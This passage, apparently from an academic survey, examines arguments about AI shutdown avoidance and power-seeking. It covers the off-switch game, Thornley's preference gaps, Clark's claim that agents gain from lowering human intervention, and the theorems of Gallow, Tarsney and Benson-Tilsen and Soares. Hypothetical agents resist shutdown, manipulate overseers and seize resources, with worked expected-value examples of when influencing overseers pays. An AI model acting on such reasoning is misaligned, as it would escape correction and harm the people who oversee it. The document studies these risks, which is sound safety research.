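If Dreamland has 90 lasting states and there are still nine outside it, entering is best with probability 90/99, or about 91%, compared with 10% when there was a single shutdown state.

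Thorstad offers defenders two answers and thinks both have drawbacks. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then we could easily remove the danger by teaching our systems that Dreamland exists. Or they can say that an intelligent agent would notice that one flock of sheep is much like another and would treat the whole region like a single shutdown state. Thorstad has some sympathy with this second answer, but defenders who accept it must abandon the method of counting states that produced the original result.

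He is right that the calculation doesn't measure survival itself, since an agent in Dreamland is still running. The calculation favours whichever side has more lasting states with independent rewards, and shutdown has only one because the modeller drew only one. But a robot that stops in the hall leaves the world in a different state from one that stops in the kitchen. If a modeller drew 90 places where the robot could choose to stop, the same robot with the same switch would go from avoiding shutdown to seeking it.

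A defender can reply that we should count only the differences that matter to the agent. Suppose the 90 states fall into *m* groups, where all states in a group have the same reward and different groups have independent rewards. Then entering Dreamland is best with probability *m*/(*m* + 9).

| Groups that differ in reward | Entering Dreamland is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
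| 90 | 91% |

A paperclip maximiser doesn't care which sheep it counts, so its *m* is 1 and Dreamland is no more attractive to it than an off switch. It can care a great deal about what happens outside, because a machine that stays out of Dreamland can still affect how many paperclips there are. The same is true of any goal about the world at large, so a defender can fairly claim that, for such goals, more of the differences that matter lie outside Dreamland.

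This seems the best answer to Thorstad, and it also explains why Dreamland wouldn't be an easy fix. But it relies on knowing something about the agent's goals. We started by treating all rewards alike because we assumed we knew nothing about them, and we now assume that the agent cares about the outside world, not its own internal states. That assumption is reasonable for systems that people build to do jobs, but it still needs evidence about those systems, which counting states can't provide.

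### A robot that would rather be corrected

If the derivation depends on what the agent wants, designers may be able to block it by choosing the goal carefully. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, describes one way to do this. A robot wants whatever a particular human wants but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan, which it can carry out at once without consulting the human. It can also switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide.

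Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and the robot is 60% confident that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows whether the plan is good will allow it if it is and stop it if it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot leaves its off switch alone because a working switch raises the expected value of what the robot itself cares about.

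But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which exceeds the value of acting only if *e* is below 40%. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting will wait if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect human | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
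|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same three choices as a game in which chance sets the plan's value and only the human learns that value. It also warns that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a step in which the human tells the robot something about their preferences and the robot estimates the rest. In that version, the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't enough by itself. In the middle row of the table, where the human is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 8.5 and the robot acts at once despite some doubt about the plan.

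The design also works only if the human's decision is evidence about something the robot values. A paperclip maximiser may be very unsure what people want, but it has no reason to wait for their decision, because that decision is not evidence about how to make more paperclips. Designers must first make the system care about what people want, which Carlsmith considers the hardest part.

### Leaving the button alone

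Thornley wants an agent that does its job well, shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, and neither prevents nor causes the pressing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out and criticises Thornley's theorem about why such an agent is difficult to build.

In the theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it always wants a higher chance of what it likes better. He also assumes that it plans by predicting its own later choices and doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

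Suppose an agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutting down at 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. The agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7, lowering the chance 9.4, and raising it 4.6, so the agent lowers the chance. If the values of running and shutting down were swapped, it would raise the chance instead. An agent that ranks every pair of outcomes will leave the button alone only if it values the two outcomes exactly equally, so even a tiny difference would lead it to interfere.

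Thornley proposes an agent with gaps in its preferences. It prefers one possible future to another only if both last equally long before shutdown. If it will run for an hour, it would rather make ten paperclips than five. But it has no preference between an hour with ten and a day with a thousand, and adding a paperclip to one of them doesn't create a preference. It therefore has no reason to give up paperclips to run for longer.

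Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents towards this pattern in small grid worlds. As Thorstad describes it, they rewarded the agents both for collecting as many coins as possible in the time available and for choosing at random between shorter and longer games. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad thinks this safety means giving up a lot of reward. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent touches a button that adds three more. If the short game allows one coin and the long game two, an ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets two coins, while one that picks each length half the time averages 1.5. If the long game allowed 100 coins, the second agent would average 50.5 and miss nearly half of them. It would still get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because the measure compares each game only with the best possible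 game of the same length. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem.

How much this matters depends on why the game is about to end. If people want to switch the system off, they want it to be indifferent to the extra coins. But a delivery robot that is indifferent to recharging will often run out of battery halfway through its round.

Preference gaps also cause problems with gambles. Suppose an agent can't weigh gains in one good against losses in another. A coin toss will give it 4 more of the first and 2 fewer of the second, or the other way round, so on average it gains 1 of each. The toss looks attractive, but the agent wouldn't prefer either result to what it has now. It seems reasonable to prefer one option to another only if you prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*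 (2023) shows that this principle conflicts with the independence axiom, given some natural constraints on the gaps. It isn't obvious how much this affects an agent whose only gaps are about how long it runs, but its designers would have to decide how it treats gambles.

Thorstad's more basic objection is that we may not need such an unusual agent. His dog wants to eat something horrible on the pavement but drops it when told to. An agent can likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. One reason is that the request is evidence that carrying on could be harmful. Suppose the agent in the earlier example took an urgent request to mean a 20% chance that carrying on would cause a disaster worth −100. Carrying on would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, while shutting down would be worth 4. An agent that respects people's wishes might also dislike ignoring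 a request, which would contradict Thornley's assumption that tampering doesn't matter to the agent.

This is a good objection if the agent dislikes disasters or cares what people want. A paperclip maximiser would learn from the request only that someone was about to press the button, and would hurry to prevent it. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects agents to be so indifferent to us has to argue for it. He says his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". Thornley argues only that it would be hard to build agents that always do what we want, which is much weaker than the claim that they would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe.

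### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to derive the incentive without counting states or assuming anything about how likely each goal is. Any goal that takes time can fail if people switch the agent off or change its goal halfway through. Clark treats this possibility as a cost. If the agent would achieve X without interference, people intervene with probability *v*, and an intervention costs it L on average, it can expect to achieve

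X − vL

With X = 100, *v* = 0.2 and L = 60, X − *v*L is 88. If people became half as likely to intervene (*v* = 0.1), it would be 94. The agent therefore gains from a lower *v*, whatever its goal is, and redrawing the map as Thorstad does doesn't change this.

The agent could accept the loss, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge or try to remove them, and Clark doesn't conclude that it would attack anyone. Suppose an influence campaign uses 1 point and has an even chance of recovering 8 of the 12 points that the agent expects to lose. If it backfires, the resulting intervention makes the agent lose 80 points instead of 12. With a 2% chance of backfiring, the campaign has an expected gain of 4 − 1 − 0.02 × 68 = 1.64 points. With a 10% chance, it has an expected loss of 3.8 points, so the agent does better to comply. Removing humanity would recover all 12 points, but if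 the agent then lost 30 because nobody was running the power stations, it would end up worse off even if removal were certain to succeed and used no resources. Clark compares this with employees and firms, who almost never try to get rid of those they answer to but quite often lobby them or make themselves hard to replace.

Clark also argues that a goal of looking after people wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive. Killing everyone would defeat such a goal, but manipulating the few people who can intervene might barely affect it. Clark guesses that about 20,000 people out of 8.1 billion can intervene, which is 0.00025%. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, even manipulation that destroyed all the welfare of those 20,000 would be worth it to the agent as long as it recovered more than 0.00025% of the goal.

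This calculation assumes that only the overseers are harmed and that the agent's goal is worth as much as the whole population's welfare. Clark accepts that it fails if losing control of their government harms everyone, or if the goal forbids manipulation outright. Clark says this rules out every developed philosophical theory on which the autonomy of the governed matters. The calculation still applies to cruder goals, such as welfare as measured by some survey, which Clark thinks training is more likely to produce.

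Clark calls the central claim "nearly analytic", meaning that it follows almost from the definitions alone. If interruptions are pure loss, fewer of them are better. The argument therefore depends on its conditions, which Clark lists carefully. The agent must need to keep running to achieve its goal, so a machine that can start an automatic factory and leave it to run has no such reason to survive. The argument also doesn't cover agents with the preference gaps Thornley describes, because Clark assumes complete preferences. Nor does it establish how strong the incentive is, so it supports Goal Realisation for the goals it covers but not yet Goal Pursuit.

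The most demanding condition is that the agent must see no value in being corrected. It must be sure of its goal, like the robot in the bottom row of the off-switch table, and expect people to catch none of its mistakes. Clark admits that nobody has tested whether real systems are like this, and it would be odd for a capable planner to assume that it never makes mistakes that others might notice. If the agent in the example expects to lose 12 points to interference but expects the same people to catch errors that would have lost it 15, it is 3 points better off with people who can stop it.

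## Deriving power-seeking when the goals are unknown

The shutdown theorem depends on the map the modeller draws, and Clark's argument depends on whether the agent sees any value in being corrected. Gallow and Tarsney ask more generally whether we can predict any of an agent's choices if we know that it chooses well but know nothing about what it wants. They replace the step-by-step rewards of reinforcement learning with expected utility over outcomes, and they treat the agent's goals as random. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", while Tarsney finds "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the claim about power. Their theorems don't conflict, and much of the difference between their conclusions comes from what they assume about outcomes and goals.

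### A goal drawn at random

Gallow describes the desires of Sia, his imagined superintelligence, with a function that assigns a number to every possible world. A world is one complete way history could turn out. He calls Sia's desires randomly sampled if our probabilities for them meet three conditions.

- On average, we expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well. Call this average μ.
- Sia is as likely to value a world at *x* or more above μ as at *x* or more below it.
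- Learning how much Sia values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others.

He also assumes that Sia faces a "grand world" decision, in which worlds are detailed enough to include the choice itself. Suppose Sia wants to calculate the digits of π and could take a break to turn people's atoms into computers. It might mind the interruption, so a world with a billion digits and no break is different from one with a billion digits and a break. In a "small world" decision, the two acts could lead to the same world. In a grand-world decision, any given act is the best one under some desires. Even an act with a completely uncertain result could be best, if Sia likes surprises.

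Gallow proves that, for any two acts in a one-off choice, such as seizing the power grid and watering the plants, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because every set of desires Sia could have has a mirror image, in which a world valued at 3 above μ is instead valued at 3 below. The conditions make the two sets equally probable, and if Sia would prefer seizing the power grid with one set, it would prefer watering the plants with the other.

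It follows that no act in a one-off choice has more than a 50% chance of being the best, because an act must beat every alternative to be the best, and it beats any particular one only half the time. This is why Gallow uses such a low standard for convergence, which requires only that one of *n* acts have a better than 1/*n* chance of being the best.

### Leaving less to chance

Some acts meet that standard. If an act has one certain result, its value to Sia is the value of a single world, which could be very high or very low. If it could lead to any of a hundred worlds, its value is an average over all of them, which will usually be close to μ. An act with a certain result is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst on the list.

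Gallow proves this for desires that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The spread of an act's possible values to Sia is then proportional to

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia performs act A. The quantity is 1 for a certain result and falls as the probability spreads over more worlds. In his illustration, Sia chooses three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. We get exactly these figures from the following acts.

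| Possible results of the act | ‖P_A‖ | Chance that Sia chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| One, for certain | 1 | 38% |
| Two, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% |
| Four, equally likely | 0.50 | 29% |

If the second and third acts left almost everything to chance, the first act's probability of being the best would approach 50%, and the other two would each approach 25%. No act's probability can fall below 25%, because even an act whose value is sure to be average is the best whenever both alternatives turn out below average, and each of them does so half the time. With *n* acts, the minimum is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 12.5% for four acts and less than 0.1% for eleven.

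Gallow doesn't think that gathering resources or developing technology generally leaves less to chance. If Sia makes itself cleverer, it can't foresee what its cleverer self will choose. The success of a plan to exterminate humanity would depend on how people responded, which is hard to predict even if the world afterwards would be very predictable. Even a real bias towards an act can leave it very unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but they will hardly ever pick 500,000,000.

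These results are less reassuring than they may seem. If seizing power is one of four acts, a random Sia has at least a one-in-eight chance of doing it. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But we shouldn't treat either number as a forecast, because the number of acts depends on how finely we describe them.

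### Choices that lead to more choices

An instrumental goal prepares an agent for later choices, so a one-off choice leaves out most of what matters. In a sequence of choices, philosophers disagree about what rationality requires. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best when the time comes. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will choose at each later stage and picks its first step accordingly. (An agent that can bind itself in advance, like Ulysses at the mast, behaves like a resolute one.)

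Gallow imagines a game in which Sia sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, Sia is equally likely to prefer either prize in any pair, but the first is the best of all ten only 10% of the time, so Sia waits on the first day with probability 90%. A resolute Sia waits because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting, while a sophisticated Sia waits because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. The two kinds of chooser agree here, though Gallow says the bias need not be equally strong for both in general.

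The 50–50 result applies to whole plans and doesn't carry over to first moves. A commenter on Gallow's online draft argued that most random agents would begin by gaining technology and resources, because more control over the future helps with nearly any goal. Gallow replied that two biases compete. More plans begin with a step that opens up later choices, but these plans may also leave more to chance, and he had "no idea which of these biases will win out". The commenter then proposed an example that avoids both biases. Sia can spend its first turn improving its technology, so that each later action has ten times the effect. The number of actions stays the same, and every result is certain. A given plan with the improvement is as likely to beat a given plan without it as to lose to it, yet for almost all goals the best plan could still begin with the improvement.

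He has two reasons for not calling this a bias towards power. A future without people might contain fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing us to make decisions. An act can also allow more choices without guaranteeing them. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with randomly chosen goals will probably play.

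We can quantify this for a game of at most two rounds, which can end in five ways: safe at once, dead in the first round, safe after one round, dead in the second, or alive after both. If Sia's values for the five endings are independent and normally distributed, it plays in the first round with probability 64%. With only one round, the probability would be 50%.

The example shows that a bias towards more choices can favour a risk of death, but this result depends on the safe option leaving no further choices. Suppose instead that there is only one round and that Sia, if it survives, can choose among nine different futures, whichever option it took. It then takes the safe option roughly 62% of the time, because it would lose those nine futures by dying. For an agent with a long life and many choices ahead, the two biases Gallow separates, towards more choices and towards survival, would usually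 favour the same option.

### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney defines power first and then asks whether random agents would choose it. His agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. At any point, its options are the probability distributions over final outcomes (lotteries) that its possible strategies would produce. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of these lotteries.

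Tarsney places weaker conditions on his random agents than Gallow does. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change the probability of the whole assignment. Every range of possible assignments must have a nonzero probability. The agent must also care about something, meaning that the probability of it valuing every outcome equally is zero. Tarsney doesn't assume that an agent's utilities are independent or symmetric about an average.

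He then distinguishes three grades of convergence. Suppose we have some way of ranking one position above another.

- The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one.
- It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher position.
- It is absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher position with probability 1.

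Each must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions. He tests four definitions of greater power. In the table below, the only outcomes are tea, coffee and water. The third example uses the probabilities from Tarsney's counterexample. The percentages assume that utilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Definition of more power | Less powerful position | More powerful position | Chooses more power | Convergence |
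|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: all the same lotteries and some extra ones | Tea | Tea or coffee | 75% | Strict |
| Interiority: all the same lotteries, with room to move in every direction | An equal chance of each drink | The same, but the agent may move up to 10 percentage points from any drink to any other | 100% | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion: a relabelled copy of the lotteries and some extra ones | 1/2 tea, 1/3 coffee, 1/6 water | Either 1/3 tea, 1/2 coffee, 1/6 water, or 1/6 tea, 2/3 coffee, 1/6 water | 50% | Weak |
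| Permuted interiority: a relabelled copy, with room to move in every direction | 80% tea, 10% coffee, 10% water | 80% coffee, 10% tea, 10% water, and the agent may move up to 5 points | 52% | Strict |

In the proof for inclusion, the larger set is never worse because it offers the agent everything the smaller one does. For some goals, one of the extra lotteries is better than everything in the smaller set, and Tarsney's second condition gives those goals some probability. In the example, half of all agents prefer coffee and choose the larger set. The other half don't care which position they are in and toss a coin, so 75% of all agents choose the larger set.

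Under interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent to everything strictly prefers the more powerful position. There, the agent can start from the lottery it likes best in the less powerful position and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

Permuted inclusion allows relabelling because we don't know which outcomes the agent wants, so the ability to get coffee should count for as much as the ability to get tea. A random agent is as likely to prefer the original set as its copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make the copy worse. But the added lotteries may not change any agent's choice. In the example, agents that prefer tea to coffee choose the first position with or without the extra lottery. That lottery offers even more coffee, so it appeals only to agents that would choose the second position anyway.

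Permuted interiority avoids this problem because some agents are almost undecided. Suppose an agent likes tea very slightly more than coffee and can't stand water. It loses a little by moving to the position with mostly coffee, but gains more by shifting five points away from water. Agents like this create a majority in favour of the move, though only 52% in the example.

### Survival, information and resources

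These definitions cover several entries on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, the one that results without it. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority too.

Information works in a similar way. Suppose someone has tossed a coin, and the agent gets one outcome if it guesses correctly and another if it doesn't. Without looking, the agent has an even chance of each outcome. If it looks, it can get either one for certain, or ignore what it saw and keep the even chance. So free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options. Money, energy and computing power increase power by interiority, provided that they help with any goal the agent could have. Tarsney admits that this assumption is a considerable idealisation.

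Tarsney replies to the objection, similar to Gallow's point about birthday candles, that these results are trivial. He says the first two are elementary but still have implications for behaviour, because an agent that gains from power will take some risk to get it. Suppose an agent values tea at 1, coffee at 0.5 and water at 0. An equal chance of each drink is worth 0.5 to it, and being able to move 10 percentage points of probability from water to tea raises that to 0.6. To gain that ability, it would accept a risk of less than one in six of ending up with water for certain.

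The more serious limitation is that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. Someone who becomes prime minister can do many things that other people can't, but can no longer spend the afternoon unrecognised in a café. Neither position's options include all of the other's, so inclusion and interiority can't rank them. Tarsney accepts that real options will rarely if ever meet these two definitions exactly, but defends the definitions as useful approximations.

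### Why no measure ranks everything

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can ensure that random agents always tend to choose the higher-ranked one. This rules out any single number for power with that property, including one he considers, which is the average, over all sets of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent could give to getting something in the set.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With four outcomes, an agent in the first position can remove one, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In the second position, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

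Suppose the agent is easy to please: it values three of the outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Removing the bad outcome guarantees it a value of 1. Boosting a good outcome leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad one, so boosting is worth 5/6. Now suppose the agent is hard to please and values one outcome at 1 and three at 0. Removing a worthless outcome gives it a 1/3 chance of the outcome it values, while boosting the valued outcome gives it a 1/2 chance.

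So random agents will tend to choose removal if most of them are easy to please, and boosting if most are hard to please. Tarsney's conditions allow both kinds of population, because they let the probabilities concentrate as closely as we like on either kind of agent. If a complete ranking puts one position higher, some permitted population will tend to choose the other. Ranking them equally also fails, because a random agent would then have to be equally likely to choose each. The candidate measure ranks them equally, giving both positions a power of 31/48, or about 0.65.

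Less extreme populations show the same effect. In each row of the following table, the four utilities are independent.

| How utilities vary | Removes an outcome | Boosts an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly low, with rare high values (exponential) | 25% | 75% |
| Mostly high, with rare low values (the mirror image) | 75% | 25% |

We can rescale each agent's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 without changing its choices. A paperclip maximiser would be hard to please, because almost every way of arranging the Earth's matter contains very few paperclips compared with the best one. An agent that only wants to avoid one particular disaster would be easy to please. The two agents want different sorts of power, and which sort is greater depends on which agent is choosing.

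### When nearly everything is within reach

Tarsney argues that this gap matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent needn't choose between removing bad outcomes and boosting good ones, since it can have its favourite. No position is better, whatever the agent's goal. Nobody could have this much power, but Tarsney shows that falling slightly short of it makes the position only slightly less attractive.

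Suppose there are 100 outcomes with independent utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent with no control gets a random outcome, worth 0.5 on average. With absolute power it would get the best outcome, worth 0.990 on average. If it could bring about any outcome it chose with 95% probability, and otherwise got a random one, it would still average 0.966. If a failed bid for power has utility 0, an agent whose prospects match these averages would accept a risk of failure of up to 49.5% for absolute power, and up to 48% for the 95% version.

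But these figures are for an agent that starts with no control. If it could already choose freely among half of the outcomes, it would accept a risk of only about 1% for absolute power. Tarsney himself says that near-absolute power would tempt most agents unless they are already doing well or would have to risk or give up a great deal to seek it. He contrasts this with a world like ours, where even the most powerful people come nowhere near absolute power, and seeking more is dangerous and rules out a quiet private life. In that world, he thinks, convergence may be of rather little use for predicting what AI systems will do.

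The prediction is therefore most definite for a system that is far more capable than everything around it and would otherwise have poor prospects. That description fits the classic stories about a single superintelligence better than a future with many systems of similar ability. Theorems about goals can't be used to predict whether we'll ever build a system that far ahead of the rest, because that depends on technology and politics.

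### Where the theorems agree

| | Turner and colleagues | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Endless movement around a finite map | One-off choices and sequences | Finite decision trees |
| What the agent values | Each state it visits | Whole worlds, including the choices that led there | Final outcomes |
| What we assume about goals | Any distribution, compared with all its reorderings | Equal averages, symmetry about the average, independence | Reordering changes nothing, no range ruled out, no complete indifference |
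| What random agents favour | Actions that keep more options open | Acts that leave less to chance or allow more choices later | Positions with a wider range of lotteries, where we can compare them |

The three treatments agree on quite a lot. If the first prize in Gallow's game is shutdown and the other nine are lasting states in which the agent keeps running, Sia waits 90% of the time. The shutdown theorem gives the same 90% for an agent with nine ways of staying on. Both results hold because one option leads to a copy of what the other leads to, plus something more.

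The disagreement comes mostly from grand worlds. Tarsney's inclusion requires two positions to share some outcomes, such as tea that the agent could get either way. In a grand-world decision, positions never share outcomes, because tea after one choice and tea after the other count as different worlds. Inclusion and interiority therefore can't rank any two acts in such a decision. Strictly speaking, permuted interiority can't either, because no agent can bring about worlds in which it chose differently. This is why Gallow finds no act that every agent would choose.

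Permuted inclusion still applies and becomes stronger. It failed to be strictly convergent only because the two positions shared outcomes, so every agent on one side of the tea-and-coffee question chose the same way. This can't happen if tea after one choice is a different world from tea after the other. With independent, normally distributed values for the six worlds, the proportion choosing the more powerful position rises from 50% to 54%. So even on Gallow's assumptions, random agents are more likely to choose a position that offers a copy of the alternative and something extra.

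The case for seeking near-absolute power also survives the change, though not for every agent, because seeking power rules out every world in which the agent never sought it. Suppose seeking power lets the agent choose among 999 worlds and abstaining lets it choose among 99 others, all with independent values. The best world is then among the 999 about 91% of the time. But if values have a ceiling, the 900 extra options add very little value on average, so a small risk or a mild distaste for the struggle would stop many of these agents. Tarsney discusses such distaste as a complication, and suggests that if we are truly ignorant of an agent's goals, we should think it as likely to want power for its own sake as to dislike it, so the overall lean towards power could remain.

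### Is a random goal a neutral assumption?

Modelling an agent's goal as random is supposed to express our ignorance of it, but a probability distribution over goals contains much more than the assumption that we should treat the options alike. That assumption seems honest when we know nothing about the goal, since we have no reason to think that the agent favours, say, tea over coffee.

Under Gallow's second condition, for example, hard-to-please desires are no more common than easy-to-please ones. The 50–50 result depends on this condition. Suppose Sia can either bring about one world for certain or toss a coin between two others. If desires are symmetric in this way, it is equally likely to prefer either act. If high values are rare, as in the exponential distribution, it prefers the coin toss 56% of the time, because the toss has two chances of including a world it values highly. If low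 values are rare instead, it prefers the certain act 56% of the time. Not knowing what Sia wants doesn't tell us which of these distributions to use.

Tarsney avoids choosing by requiring results that hold for all of them, so he can't rank every pair of positions. Gallow does choose, and gets an answer for every pair of acts. Neither approach lets us predict every decision starting from pure ignorance.

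Independence is harder to defend. Several readers of Gallow's draft objected that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. If the two possible results of a coin toss differ only in where a speck of dust lands, Sia will hardly care which it gets, so the toss leaves nothing important to chance. But Gallow's model would treat the toss as a gamble between two unrelated worlds.

Dropping the independence assumption can also strengthen the case for power. Suppose an agent can turn a dial left or right by either 1 notch or 10, so that large and small moves offer two options each. If every position has an independent value, a large move is best half the time. If values instead follow a random walk in each direction from the starting point, with a normally distributed step at every notch, neighbouring positions have similar values. A large move is then best 68% of the time, because distant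 positions differ more in value from the starting point, and the better of two distant positions is usually better than the better of two near ones. More influence can therefore be attractive even when it adds no options, which is a small version of what the commenter with the technology example had in mind.

When a commenter doubted that the models matched reality, Gallow answered that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, trying to be charitable to the convergence thesis. He asked which distribution would be right if his was wrong. That's a fair challenge to anyone who says that "most goals" lead to power. One commenter answered that the only distribution that isn't arbitrary is the one our actual training methods produce.

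Thorstad makes a similar point about the shutdown theorem. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Swapping the 3 with another state's value produces an agent that avoids shutdown, as do most reorderings of the values. Thorstad calls these reorderings "motivationally inert" because the agent acts only on the values it has. They matter only if slightly different training could easily have produced one of them. That may be true of some systems, but counting reorderings provides no evidence that it is.

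How an AI is trained gives us some evidence about its goals. A company that trains a robot to fetch coffee has more reason to expect a goal connected with coffee than one connected with the arrangement of sand on Mars, even if the robot's goal isn't quite what the company intended. Gallow raises this worry at the start of his paper and sets it aside for the sake of argument. Tarsney says at the end of his paper that he has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

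## Deriving resource acquisition and goal preservation

Gallow and Tarsney asked what an agent would do if we knew nothing about its goal. In the paperclip story, we do know that the machine neither dislikes people nor cares about them. To examine the hope that such a machine would leave us alone, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) asked in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* what an agent would do to a part of the world that doesn't matter to it.

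### A meadow the machine doesn't care about

Their model divides the world into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region and divides its stock of resources among them. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource because it lets the agent turn some things into others. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it picks the strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

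The theorems are about what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in a region that returns all the resources it uses and yields something extra. For example, making solar panels takes energy, but the panels later produce more energy than it took to make them.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and it can take the lunch using only resources that its best strategy leaves idle. Doing so leaves it no worse off, so at least one optimal strategy gets resources from the region, though others may not. But if the extra resources let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without them, every optimal strategy takes some. This is because a strategy that gets nothing from the region can do no better elsewhere than the best result possible without its resources. The strategy that takes the lunch does better than that, and it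 loses nothing in the region itself because the agent is indifferent to what happens there.

The result also holds for an agent that cares a little. Let Δ be the difference in value between the best and worst states of the region. The agent still takes resources if

value elsewhere with them > best value elsewhere without them + Δ

Suppose a machine can make 100 paperclips without the resources of a nearby meadow and 130 with them. If the machine doesn't care about the meadow, it takes some of those resources. If the difference between the meadow at its best and at its worst is worth 20 paperclips to the machine, it still takes some, because 130 is more than 100 plus 20. If the difference is worth 40, the theorem no longer applies and the meadow may be safe.

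So an agent might leave a region alone because getting the resources there would use up more than it gained, because it has no use for more, or because it values the region as it is. The last reason applies only if the agent values the region's current state, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares show with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can permanently burn a bit to get one unit of energy, or use one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may give some regions more weight than others.

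Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110 and like it that way, while the only other region reads 0000. The agent starts with no energy. If it gives the people's region no weight, it burns all four of their bits and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. If it gives both regions equal weight, it does best by burning three of the six 0s and turning the other three into 1s. It leaves the people's two 1s alone but burns or flips both of their 0s. The people lose the pattern they liked even when the agent cares about their region, because it wants something different from that region.

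### From some resources to all of them

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, under very general assumptions, intelligent rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". However, their general theorems guarantee only that an agent will take at least one action in the region that yields something new. Picking a single apple in the meadow would be enough. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips the region because another 1 is always an improvement, burning a bit provides enough resources to create one, and nobody resists.

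The theorems also don't show how common such goals are. The model contains no probability distribution over goals. It gives conditions, and we would still have to find out how many goals meet them. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post about the work that led to Turner and colleagues' theorems, interprets the model as suggesting that the vast majority of utility functions would encourage an agent to control much of the future, given an assumption about those functions. Tarsney objects that the model also makes detailed assumptions about the environment, so it gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

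Two of these assumptions understate what an agent gives up by acquiring resources. One is that the agent can act in every region at once, so stripping the Earth never delays its work in the asteroid belt. The other is that only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by taking a long time.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that abundant resources elsewhere don't give an agent a reason to ignore those on Earth. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold about 100 million joules, equal to ten days' sunlight. Anyone who expects the agent to ignore this energy must argue that it isn't worth the resources needed to collect it. That seems right for an agent that can always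 use more resources and has no deadline, but an agent with limited time or attention would start with the best sources and might never reach the rest.

Bostrom made the stronger claim explicitly. In a passage Gallow quotes, he says that even an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources". Whether a reason to acquire some resources extends to acquiring unlimited resources depends on how quickly extra resources stop helping and how much the agent must give up to get them.

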